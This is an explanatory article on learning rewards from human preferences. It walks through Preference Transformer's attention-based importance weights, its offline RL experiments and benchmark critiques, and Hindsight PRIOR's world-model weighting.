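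*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy with each segment directly. Its method, DPPO, measures the average distance between a segment's actions and those the policy would choose in the same states. It trains the policy to be closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one.

DPPO first trains a predictor on the human comparisons, then uses it to label pairs from a much larger set of recordings. The predictor sometimes predicted a strong preference between two almost identical segments, so An and colleagues also train it to give predictions near 50:50 for segments that largely overlap. On offline tasks with human labels, the method matched or beat the earlier methods they tested.

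An and colleagues point out that people may focus on only one part of a segment. Their predictor can learn to do this too, because it evaluates each segment as a whole, without having to add up step rewards. But the distance that trains the policy is an average over every step. So if a person prefers a segment for its clean landing, the policy also learns to copy the stumble before it.

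## Preference Transformer (2023): how the model works

DPPO's predictor can respond to one part of a segment, but it does not show which part. In Preference Transformer, by Kim and colleagues, a transformer produces a reward and an importance weight for every step. The weight sets how much that step's reward counts in the segment's score.

Chatbot developers already used transformers as reward models, since a single word means little without the words before it. Besides using a transformer, Kim and colleagues changed the preference model, replacing the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum.

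### Two assumptions about people

Kim and colleagues suspected that earlier methods needed so many labels because they modeled human preferences poorly. Those methods assumed that rewards are Markovian and that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards with equal weight.

The Preference Transformer paper gives two reasons for doubting the first assumption. The first, which Early and colleagues had worked on, is that the state often leaves out something that matters to the task. The second is that people watch a clip from beginning to end, so early events can influence how they rate later ones. Someone who has just seen a robot stumble may find its next stride shaky, even if the same stride would have looked fine without the stumble.

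Preference Transformer argues against equal weights, saying that people are "highly sensitive to remarkable moments," and cites two pieces of research. The first tracked the eyes of people playing video games and found that they took longer to react and moved their eyes more often in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. But these players had to decide what to do next rather than judge a finished clip.

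The second is Daniel Kahneman's *Evaluation by Moments* (2000), a chapter on how people judge the good and bad incidents in their lives. It builds on the peak-end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) describes the 1993 experiment that first tested the rule directly. Participants watched short, plotless films and moved a slider to show how they felt. The peak and the end of these ratings best predicted how they rated the whole film afterwards.

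The films resemble the clips that labellers see, although the participants were rating their own feelings rather than someone's performance. Later evidence for the rule is mixed. Strijbosch and colleagues showed 40 students a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes, with pleasant and violent scenes, and found that average ratings predicted their memories better than peaks and ends did. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, the rule has weaker support in everyday episodes that arouse little emotion. A three-second clip of a simulated robot is as simple as the 1993 films but probably much less moving, so it is hard to know which of these results applies.

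Bewley and Lecue (2021) applied this research to reward learning before Kim and colleagues did. Their paper, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, pointed out that the peak-end rule conflicts with an unweighted sum. They still divided the credit for a trajectory evenly among its steps, because a program can't identify beforehand which steps mattered.

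An ordinary sum of rewards can account for a remarkable moment without importance weights, because a large negative reward can make a fall dominate the total. A sum works less well when a moment's importance depends on the rest of the clip, as in the peak-end rule. For example, a stumble is the worst moment in a clip of good strides, but not in a clip that ends with a fall.

### The new preference model

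For a segment of H steps, Preference Transformer calculates the score

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat r_t$$

where r̂ₜ is the reward for step t and wₜ is its importance weight. The scores of two segments then go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards.

The reward r̂ₜ can depend only on the segment up to step t, while the weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment.

Suppose two clips are identical through step 30, when a robot stumbles. In the first clip it recovers, and in the second it falls at step 90. The stumble must get the same reward in both clips, but its weight can be large in the first, where nothing worse happens, and small in the second. This fits how people judge clips, because they see events in order but choose only after both clips have finished.

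A reward model with memory could predict the same choice by adjusting the reward at step 90 to correct the total, but a weight can change how much the stumble counts without changing any other step's reward.

### How self-attention works

The reward and the weight both rely on self-attention, the central operation of a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text. A transformer first turns each item in a sequence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item. The items are words or parts of words in a text, and states and actions in a trajectory. Self-attention then updates each embedding with information from other items in the sequence.

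To do this, the network calculates a query, a key and a value from every embedding. It gets each one by multiplying the embedding by a different table of learned numbers, and it uses the same three tables for all items. To update item i, the network compares the query of item i with the key of every item t by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A high dot product means item t is relevant to item i.

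A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights:

$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_u}}$$

The weights for each query are positive and sum to 1. The output for item i is the average of all the values, weighted by aᵢₜ.

For example, suppose one item's query has scores of 0, 2 and 0 with the keys of three items. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the values are 5, 1 and 3, the output is about 1.6, close to the second item's value. The training data has no labels for which items are relevant to each other. Training adjusts the three tables until the outputs are useful for the final prediction.

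Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the length of the keys. Long keys tend to produce large dot products, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one item and hardly responds to small changes, which slows learning. The formula in the Preference Transformer paper leaves out this division.

In an LSTM, information from the first step of a 100-step segment has to remain in memory through 99 updates to affect the last step. Self-attention connects the two steps directly, which makes such links easier to learn. But it compares every item with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence's length.

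### Causal and bidirectional attention

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, define two versions of self-attention that differ only in which items each query can use. In bidirectional attention, each query is compared with the keys of all items. In causal attention, which they call unidirectional, each query can use only the keys of the same item and earlier ones. The scores of later items are set to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly 0.

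When the scores are 0, 2 and 0, a causal query from the second item excludes the third item and weights the first two at about 0.12 and 0.88. A query from the first item can use only that item, which gets a weight of 1.

Causal attention lets a network process a sequence as it unfolds, because later items can't change earlier outputs. Language models that write text one word at a time depend on this. Bidirectional attention needs the complete sequence, so it suits a judgement made after the sequence ends.

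On its own, bidirectional attention also ignores the order of the items. It would treat an agent that collects a key and then visits the treasure the same as one that visits the treasure first. Transformers therefore add to each item a positional embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the item's place in the sequence.

### From a clip to a score

Preference Transformer calculates the rewards with causal attention and the weights with bidirectional attention. Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments, each lasting three seconds as a clip.

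The network first turns each state and each action into an embedding of 256 numbers, so a segment becomes a sequence of 200 embeddings. The state and action from the same step share a positional embedding, which marks them as simultaneous.

These embeddings go into a causal transformer with the same design as GPT, OpenAI's early language model. In most of the experiments it has only one layer, with four attention heads. Each head computes self-attention with its own tables, so different heads can pick up different relationships between steps. For each step, the transformer outputs a list of numbers, xₜ, that summarises the segment up to that step.

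The second part is a new layer that Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer. As in ordinary self-attention, it calculates a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value from each xₜ, but here the value is a single number, the reward r̂ₜ, instead of a list of numbers. Because xₜ contains no information from after step t, the reward doesn't depend on later steps.

The layer then applies bidirectional attention. For each step i, it compares the query qᵢ with all H keys and calculates a weighted average of the rewards:

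$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it} \, \hat r_t$$

This gives H averages, one for each query. The score of the segment is their mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}$$

The importance weight of a step is therefore the average attention it receives from all the queries in the segment. A step has a high weight if its key matches many of the queries.

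The following numbers are invented to show the calculation for a segment of three steps with rewards of 0, 4 and 0:

| | Attention to step 1 | Attention to step 2 | Attention to step 3 | Average reward zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of step 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Query of step 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Query of step 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| Mean of the three | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

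The last row contains the importance weights (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1) and the segment's score (3.2). Multiplying each reward by its importance weight and adding the results gives the same score: 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.2.

### Weights that sum to 1

Each row of attention weights sums to 1, and the importance weights are the mean of these rows, so they also sum to 1:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it} = \frac{1}{H} \times H = 1$$

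Kim and colleagues describe their preference model as a generalisation of the standard one. The two would match if the reward depended only on the current state and action and every weight were 1. This holds for the general formula for S, but the network they built can't give every step a weight of 1. If all the steps in a 100-step segment are equally important, each has a weight of 0.01, and the score is the mean of the rewards instead of their sum.

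The difference is harmless if all segments have the same length. Multiplying every reward by 100 turns the mean back into the original sum, so the network can still reproduce any prediction of the 2017 model. The larger rewards don't affect the agent either, because Kim and colleagues rescale them before training it, using the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset.

The two models would give different predictions for segments of different lengths. If every step has a reward of 1, segments of 50 and 100 steps have sums of 50 and 100 but the same mean. The sum would fit the preferences of someone who chooses the longer segment because the robot kept going longer, while the mean would fit those of someone who cares only about how well it ran.

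Because the weights are positive and sum to 1, a segment's score lies between its lowest and highest reward. Different weights represent different ways of judging a segment. Equal weights give the average, which predicted memories best in the virtual reality experiment. A weight of ½ on the most extreme moment and ½ on the last step gives a simple version of the peak-end rule. Kim and colleagues did not have to choose between these rules in advance, because the model can learn which one people follow if there are enough labels to tell them apart.

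As in the standard model, the labels don't determine the level of the rewards. The weights sum to 1, so adding 10 to every reward raises every segment's score by 10 and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

### What the comparisons teach the network

Kim and colleagues train the whole network with the usual cross-entropy loss on people's choices. Nobody labels which moments are important, so the network has to learn both the importance weights and the rewards from the same comparisons. Training on 1,000 human preference labels took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

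Raising r̂ₜ by 1 raises the segment's score by wₜ, so a comparison now pushes each reward in proportion to its step's weight instead of pushing all of them equally. In the segment from the table, the middle step gets eight times as strong a push as either of its neighbours. If the weights are right, the reward model should need fewer comparisons to learn which steps deserve credit, but wrong weights direct the credit to the wrong step.

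Training also changes the weights. It can raise a preferred segment's score by shifting weight towards steps with above-average rewards, and lower a rejected segment's score by shifting weight towards its worst steps. Steps with very high or very low rewards therefore tend to gain weight, much as the peak-end rule would suggest. But this would happen to some extent even if the labeller had weighed every step equally, because shifting the weights this way reduces the loss.

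The weights also give the network more ways to fit the same choice, and each gives the agent different rewards. The score of 3.2 could come from rewards of (0, 4, 0) with a weight of 0.8 on the middle step, (0, 9.6, 0) with equal weights, or (4, 0, 0) with a weight of 0.8 on the first step.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, object that this approach to credit assignment makes the reward model more complex and ties it to one architecture. To get the weights, a developer has to use this kind of transformer as the reward model instead of the small networks that PEBBLE used.

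### What the agent receives

After training the reward model, Kim and colleagues use it to label every step of the recorded data with a reward, then train the agent on these rewards with IQL. To get the reward for a step, they feed the model the 100 steps ending with that step and take the last value, r̂ₜ. This labeling does not use the importance weights or the preference attention that produces them.

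There is a practical reason to leave out the importance weights, though the paper doesn't discuss it. A step's weight depends on the segment it is in. A step in the middle of a long run falls within 100 different 100-step segments, and may be the most important step in one and insignificant in another. The weight can also depend on what happens later, which an agent learning online would not know yet. The reward has neither problem, because it depends only on the past.

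But the reward model learned to predict people's choices with the weights, and the rewards alone may rank behaviour differently. The next example is an illustration and not a result from the paper. It compares the three-step segment from the table, A, with a steadier segment, B:

| | Rewards | Importance weights | Score | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0, 4, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.2 | 4 |
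| Segment B | 2, 2, 2 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2 | 6 |

A might show a robot making one spectacular leap, and B a robot jogging steadily. A's score is 1.2 higher than B's, so the model predicts that a person prefers A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·²), or about 0.77. But the agent collects a total reward of 4 for A and 6 for B. If it can choose between the two, it will learn to jog, even though the reward model predicts that people would rather see the leap.

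The 2017 model can't produce this reversal within a segment, because it predicts people's choices from the same sum of rewards that the agent collects. To explain a preference for A over B, it must give A the higher total reward. In Preference Transformer, a high weight can explain part of the preference, so the reward can be smaller. When the program drops the weight, its contribution to explaining the preference is lost.

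The sum will usually rank segments in the same order as the score if the weights are nearly equal, or if the important steps also have by far the most extreme rewards. During training, the weights also make each label change the rewards most at the steps that seem important. This effect on the rewards remains after the weights are removed, so the agent may still benefit from the weights indirectly.

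Multiplying each reward by its weight and by the length of the segment would restore the right order in this example. Segment A would be worth 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 to the agent, while B would still be worth 6. A program could calculate these products in offline training, where the later steps are already recorded, but it would have to choose which of the many overlapping segments supplies the weight for each step.

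*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) counts Preference Transformer among the many methods that train a model on whole segments and then query it on single steps.

The way the program calculates rewards adds a smaller mismatch. During training, the reward for the first step of a segment depends on one step of history, the reward for the second on two, and only the reward for the last on the full 100. Once the agent is 100 steps into a run, every reward comes from this last position. In a run of 1,000 steps, the last position therefore produces 901 of the rewards, compared with one in a hundred during training. The fixed window also prevents the model from using information from more than 100 steps ago, such as the agent having picked up a key, which an LSTM could in principle retain.

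In the main experiments, the policy and the Q-function receive only the current state. They lack the memory that Early and colleagues gave their agents, so the agent can receive different rewards at two moments when its input is the same.

### Suggested uses for the weights

Kim and colleagues mention two possible ways to use the importance weights in later training, which they leave to future work. One is to choose more informative pairs for people to compare. This could reduce the number of labels needed, but it would not change the rewards the agent receives from a given reward model.

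The other is to use the weights to stabilise Q-learning, so that the Q-function learns more from some steps than from others. This would change which errors training corrects first, but the target for each step would still contain the unweighted reward. In the example, the agent would still compare a total of 4 with a total of 6.

"Preference Transformer" also suggests combining its model with the regret model of Knox and colleagues. An importance weight describes how much a moment counts in a person's judgement, whereas regret describes what the person is judging. A combined model could assume that people notice some bad decisions more than others. It would still need an estimate of how good each decision was, which was already the hardest part of using regret in a small grid world.

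## Preference Transformer (2023): what the experiments show

Kim and colleagues trained agents on twelve sets of recorded behaviour and compared three kinds of reward model: a plain Markovian network, the LSTM from Early and colleagues, and Preference Transformer. All three learned from the same human comparisons.

### Tasks and labels

Eight of the twelve datasets come from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline training. Four are AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. The other four show two robots, Hopper and Walker2D, trying to move forward. Each robot has a "medium-replay" dataset, which holds the experience of a partly trained agent, and a "medium-expert" dataset, which mixes equal amounts of behaviour from an expert and a partly trained agent. The remaining four datasets come from Robomimic, for which people steered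 a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. One skilled operator recorded two of these datasets, and six operators of varying skill recorded the other two.

The team picked pairs of 100-step segments at random and labelled them themselves, because they thought control tasks needed judges who knew robotics. They made 100 comparisons for each medium maze, 1,000 for each large one, and either 100 or 500 for each of the other datasets. According to the paper, most datasets took no more than ten minutes to label. That is hard to believe for the datasets with 500 comparisons, since it would leave at most 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips.

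As in Christiano et al. (2017), the labellers followed written priorities. In the mazes, they were to prefer the robot that headed for the goal without wandering or falling, and to mark down a robot that fell or went the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. They marked the walker down for slipping or using only one leg.

### Implicit Q-learning

The agents learned from the recordings with implicit Q-learning (IQL), using each model's rewards. If an offline agent's Q-function overrates an action that isn't in the recordings, no new experience will correct the mistake, and an ordinary algorithm will learn to choose that action.

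IQL avoids this by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates V(s), the value of a state, from the Q-values of recorded actions, using a lopsided loss:

$$\text{loss}_V = \begin{cases} \tau \,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2 & \text{if } Q(s,a) \ge V(s) \\ (1-\tau)\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions in some state, with Q-values of 0 and 10. If τ is 0.5, underestimates and overestimates count equally, and V settles at the average, 5. If τ is 0.9, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, and V settles at 9. V is then close to the value of the best recorded action, and it is used in the usual target for the Q-function, r + γV(s′).

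The policy learns by imitating the recordings, but each action counts in proportion to

$$e^{\beta (Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

With β at 0.3, the better action in the example gets about 20 times as much weight as the worse one. IQL is therefore a selective form of imitation, and its results depend on the recordings as well as the rewards.

### Scores with human and scripted labels

The D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and the robot-arm scores are success rates in percent. Each score is an average over eight runs. The runs started from different random networks but used the same comparisons, so the spread between them does not show how much the results would change with another set of labels. For the scripted rows, a program picked the segment with the higher true return.

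| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer had a higher average than the Markovian and LSTM reward models on every group of tasks. Its lead was largest in the mazes, where it more than doubled their scores. Kim and colleagues write that it "almost matches" training on the true reward. That is fair for three of the four mazes, but on the hardest one it scored 20, compared with 44 for the true reward, 6 for the Markovian model and 0 for the LSTM.

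The team also compared the maze agents by eye, without knowing which reward model had trained which agent, and generally preferred those trained with Preference Transformer. They skipped pairs in which both agents had failed.

Preference Transformer's lead in locomotion comes mainly from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 85 and the Markovian model scored 12. That gap accounts for about six-sevenths of the difference between their locomotion averages. On the two Walker2D datasets, all three models scored about the same as the true reward.

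With scripted labels, the LSTM scored higher than Preference Transformer on locomotion, but this lead too comes from a single dataset, Hopper medium-expert. The LSTM scored 86 there and Preference Transformer 39, with standard deviations of 38 and 29 points between runs. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer would lead by about eight points. Even the true reward gave very uneven results on it, averaging 74 with a standard deviation of 41, so eight runs are too few to rank the reward models there.

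### Why people and scripts disagreed

The human and scripted labellers judged the same pairs, and disagreed at a rate that Kim and colleagues call "quite high" on all tasks. In one pair of maze clips, the script chose the robot nearer the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, while the human chose the one that was further away but upright. In a pair of Walker2D clips, the script also did not account for a fall, because the hand-written reward over those three seconds did not reflect it. In a third example, the script did not account for which way the robot was heading.

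Kim and colleagues conclude that results with scripted labels can be misleading, and they call for new benchmarks designed for human preferences. The examples support this, since the human's choice is plainly more sensible in each one. But the rate of disagreement does not measure how often the script was wrong. People had written instructions to depart from the benchmark's reward in certain cases, for instance by marking down a robot that had fallen near the goal. In many of the random pairs, both robots also do about equally well, so a person and a script can easily differ without either being wrong.

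The disagreement also makes the scores harder to interpret. The benchmark grades agents by the same hand-written reward that the script uses, so an agent that learned exactly what people wanted, such as a walker that uses both legs, could lose points. The team used these scores anyway because the labellers were experts who knew the tasks.

### Memory, weights or tuning?

Preference Transformer adds both memory and importance weights to the Markovian model, so comparing the two models can't show which addition helped. Comparing it with the LSTM doesn't isolate the weights either, because the two have different kinds of memory and Preference Transformer is almost six times as large. Measuring the weights' contribution would require comparing it with a causal transformer that produces the same kind of rewards but sums them with equal weight, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

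The scripted labels were based on a plain sum of Markovian rewards over each segment, with no memory and no special weight for remarkable moments. Yet in the mazes Preference Transformer beat the Markovian model by 24 points with scripted labels, compared with 29 with human ones. Most of this advantage therefore can't come from a better account of how people judge clips. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's use of history produces a better-shaped reward, which guides the agent towards the goal sooner. This would be useful, but it isn't the benefit the new preference model was meant to bring.

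Preference Transformer's maze lead over the LSTM did grow, from 11 points with scripted labels to 25 with human ones. This could be a sign that the weights help with real people, but most of the growth comes from one medium maze, where the LSTM's score fell from 67 to 20.

Another possible explanation is that the older models were poorly tuned. Hejna and Sadigh trained their own Markovian reward model on the same human labels for the locomotion and robot-arm tasks. They tuned it carefully and cropped the labelled segments, as SURF does. With IQL, it averaged 88 on locomotion and 80 on the robot arm, against 84 and 75 for Preference Transformer. On Hopper medium-replay, it scored 70, compared with 12 for the original Markovian model, although its results still varied widely across five runs.

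This comparison is a little unfair to Preference Transformer, because Hejna and Sadigh copied its scores from the original paper and did not tune it in the same way. It still shows that a reward model without memory or importance weights can do just as well on these eight datasets. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used labels from crowd workers and found that a plain network gave more stable results than a transformer. Hejna and Sadigh did not test the mazes, so AntMaze remains the best evidence for Preference Transformer.

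### Giving the agent some history

In the main experiments the agent saw only the current state. Kim and colleagues also tried giving it some history, but this lowered its scores. With Preference Transformer, scores fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 on locomotion. With the LSTM, they fell from 24 to 20 in the mazes and from 71 to 52 on locomotion.

This seems to contradict Early and colleagues, whose agents needed the reward model's memory to do well, but the two experiments gave the agent very different information. Early's agents received the LSTM's memory, which could record whether the agent had picked up the key. Kim's received one extra number, the reward predicted for the previous step, which carries little information about earlier steps. Kim's team also kept IQL's settings from the version without history, and they suspect this is why the scores fell. The result is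 therefore not good evidence that memory is useless to an agent, though it is a reason to retune the algorithm when its input changes.

### Double backflips

The team also taught Hopper to flip backwards twice in a single jump, a behaviour that no benchmark measures. This time the agent trained online, following PEBBLE's method, and people made 100 comparisons roughly every 10,000 steps, for a total of 300. The reward model had three layers instead of the one used in the other experiments.

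Using a Preference Transformer reward model trained on 300 comparisons, the agent learned to do a double backflip and land steadily. It did not learn the behaviour with a Markovian reward model trained on the same comparisons, and Kim and colleagues' project page describes it as struggling to land. They argue that the reward must track how many times the robot has turned, which requires memory.

The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is a pair of videos. The paper reports no success rates and no test of the LSTM, which also has a memory. So the backflip may well show that remembering earlier steps is useful, but it gives no reason to think the importance weights are useful.

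### Where the weights spike

The most direct evidence about the importance weights comes from the paper's plots of predicted reward and weight for two segments from a large maze. In the first, the predicted reward rises as the robot gets closer to its goal. The weight follows a different curve and spikes where the robot turns right towards the goal. In the second, the robot struggles in a corner and then flips over. The predicted reward stays low, and the weight spikes at the flip. Videos on the project page put a brighter border around frames with high weights.

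These spikes fall at moments a person might well consider important, although the training data did not mark which moments were important. But the plots are a few chosen examples. Kim and colleagues did not ask the labellers which moments had decided their choices, or count how often the spikes matched such moments across the whole dataset. The sharp turn and the flip are also unusual movements, and that alone might explain the spikes.

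Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They find the weights hard to interpret, and on a box-closing task the model's rewards were far from the true ones.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

A more general objection is that if an agent trained offline on recordings can score well without a correct reward, a high score doesn't show that its reward model learned anything.

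Shin, Dragan and Brown tested this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) by replacing every reward in a D4RL dataset with the same number. Their offline algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones, as IQL does. On Hopper medium-replay, the agent earned a return of 1,046 with the true rewards and 1,127 with the constant one, but on a medium-sized maze with a rolling ball, the score fell from 135 to 31. The maze recordings show journeys to many different places, so the agent needs a reward to learn which one to reach.

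If all rewards are zero, IQL should behave in the same way. Q and V are then zero everywhere, so every recorded action gets equal weight and the policy imitates the data. The agent therefore performs well if the data is good.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents with zero rewards, random rewards, and the true rewards with their signs reversed, which punish what the robot is supposed to do. Some agents still did well. On Hopper medium-expert, IQL scored 95 with reversed rewards and 109 with the true ones, while plain imitation scored 54.

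Li and colleagues attribute this result to what they call a survival instinct. Offline algorithms are pessimistic: they avoid actions that might lead to situations missing from the recordings. In Hopper and Walker2D, a recording ends when the robot falls, so an agent must stay on its feet to remain in familiar situations for as long as possible. In most of these datasets, the longest runs also have the highest returns. Half-Cheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so their length gives no clue about which behavior is better. Consistent with the explanation, reversing the rewards on Half-Cheetah's medium-expert dataset cut IQL's score from 95 to 38.

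The setup of these tests somewhat helped IQL score well with the wrong rewards. Li and colleagues used the true score to choose IQL's settings separately for each kind of reward. They also edited the data with wrong rewards to remove the steps in which the robot fell. Removing those steps with the true reward lowered IQL's score on Walker2D medium-expert from 111 to 28, so removing them can matter as much as changing the reward.

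### Which results this weakens

Kim and colleagues used four of the same locomotion datasets. The table lists their scores with human labels next to the scores of Hejna and Sadigh's tuned Markovian model and of IQL with wrong rewards. Scores from different teams are only roughly comparable.

| Dataset | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Tuned Markovian (Hejna and Sadigh) | Zero reward (Li and colleagues) | Reversed reward (Li and colleagues) |
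|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 12 | 58 | 85 | 70 | 17 | 4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 58 | 39 | 69 | 103 | 53 | 95 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 72 | 77 | 71 | 69 | 16 | 0 |
| Walker2D medium-expert | 108 | 110 | 110 | 109 | 106 | 71 |

The two medium-expert datasets supply half of the evidence that Preference Transformer matches the true reward on locomotion, but they are a very weak test of reward learning. On Walker2D, an agent with no reward scored 106, so the scores of 108 to 110 are not evidence that any of the reward models learned the task. On Hopper, reversed rewards produced a higher score than all three reward models Kim and colleagues trained.

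The medium-replay datasets are a better test because they contain many different ways of moving, good and bad, and IQL did badly on both datasets with every wrong reward. Shin and colleagues' result for Hopper medium-replay looks like an exception, but their algorithm reached only about a third of an expert's return there even with the true reward, so it had not made much use of the reward. Preference Transformer's scores of 85 and 71 suggest that it learned something useful from the comparisons, but the tuned Markovian model learned about as much.

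Neither Li and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues tested AntMaze. The objection is probably weaker there, because the recordings show the robot heading for various goals, as in the ball maze. The scores also suggest this. In one of the medium mazes, agents trained with the same algorithm on the same recordings scored 19, 20 and 65 depending on which reward model they used, a difference that the recordings alone can't explain.

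The robot-arm results are harder to judge, since neither group tested those tasks either. Two of the datasets come from a single skilled operator, and Shin and colleagues found that agents trained only on expert data hardly need a reward. The averages for the three reward models are also within six points of each other, so they would be weak evidence in any case. This objection doesn't apply to the double backflip, because the agent trained online and had no recordings of backflips to imitate.

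Li and colleagues recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a control, to see how much of a score comes from the data. Kim and colleagues report no such control. Others have changed the datasets instead. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) note that most papers on offline preference learning had relied on D4RL. They built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. Gao and colleagues use their Meta-World recordings for the same reason, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses the Control Suite instead of D4RL's locomotion tasks.

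Switching to another benchmark does not necessarily give a better test of learned rewards. Li and colleagues also tested Meta-World. Their recordings mostly came from noisy copies of a successful program, and each ended as soon as the robot succeeded. On a button-pressing task, IQL succeeded 97% of the time when every reward was set to zero and 98% with the true rewards.

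## Hindsight PRIOR (2024) and SPW (2025): importance weights from outside the labels

Preference Transformer has to learn both the rewards and the importance weights from the same comparisons, and many combinations of the two explain the same choice. Two later systems get the weights from other sources, so they only have to learn the rewards from the comparisons. Hindsight PRIOR gets the weights from a network that predicts what happens next, and SPW gets them from a recording of an expert doing the task.

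In Hindsight PRIOR, Verma and Metcalf argue that when labels are few, many ways of dividing a segment's reward among its steps fit them, and training picks one more or less arbitrarily. They say the resulting reward model may fail on behaviour that nobody has compared.

Gao and colleagues, who built SPW, found a symptom of this. In a task where a robot arm closes a box, a plain Markovian reward model gave almost the same reward to every step of a segment, although the true reward varied a lot. They blame the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher total. The loss does keep pushing them apart, but more weakly. The size of its gradient with respect to the difference in totals falls from 0.5 when the totals are equal to 0.27 when the preferred segment is ahead by 1 and 0.007 when it is ahead by 5. A simpler explanation is that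 each label pushes the reward of every step in a segment equally.

More labels would help, but the number needed may be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) compared learning from one overall score per trajectory with learning from a reward at every step. If the score is the sum of the step rewards, the data needed for a near-optimal policy grows by an extra factor of the trajectory's length, so 100-step trajectories could require roughly 100 times as much data. The data needed when learning from comparisons depends on length in the same way, apart from constants set by the preference model.

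Other rules for combining steps can require far more trajectories. If a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number needed can double with each added step, reaching the order of a million at 20 steps. Ren and Xie also assume the learner knows the rule for combining steps, whereas Preference Transformer has to learn its weights as well.

### Weights from a network that predicts the future

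Hindsight PRIOR builds on PEBBLE and keeps its small reward networks and its preference model. It adds a world model, a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. The world model trains on the experience already in PEBBLE's replay buffer, so it needs no extra simulation or labels.

Verma and Metcalf start from psychological research on selective attention, which suggests that people who evaluate behaviour attend only to the parts they need for their judgement. They assume that these parts best summarise the clip, and that the best summary is the steps that best predict how it continues. Hindsight PRIOR runs a labelled segment through the world model and measures how much attention each step receives when the model predicts the state after the last step. For each step, it adds the attention to the state and to the action, then averages over the transformer's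 layers to get a weight αₜ. The weights sum to 1.

### Splitting up the predicted return

The weights enter training through return redistribution, a technique for tasks in which the reward arrives late. If a game gives a reward only at the end, for example, the technique divides that reward among the earlier steps that contributed to it. *RUDDER* and similar methods divide a return that the environment provides. Hindsight PRIOR has no such return, so it divides the return that its own reward model predicts.

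For a segment with predicted return Ĝ, the target for step t is αₜĜ, and an extra loss penalises the distance between the predicted rewards and these targets:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left( \hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G \right)^2, \qquad \hat G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r_t$$

The total loss is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons plus λ times this one. λ keeps the two losses on a similar scale, and is 1,000 for Meta-World and 5 for the DeepMind Control Suite.

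Here is a segment of three steps with invented numbers:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention from the world model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target reward | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4 |

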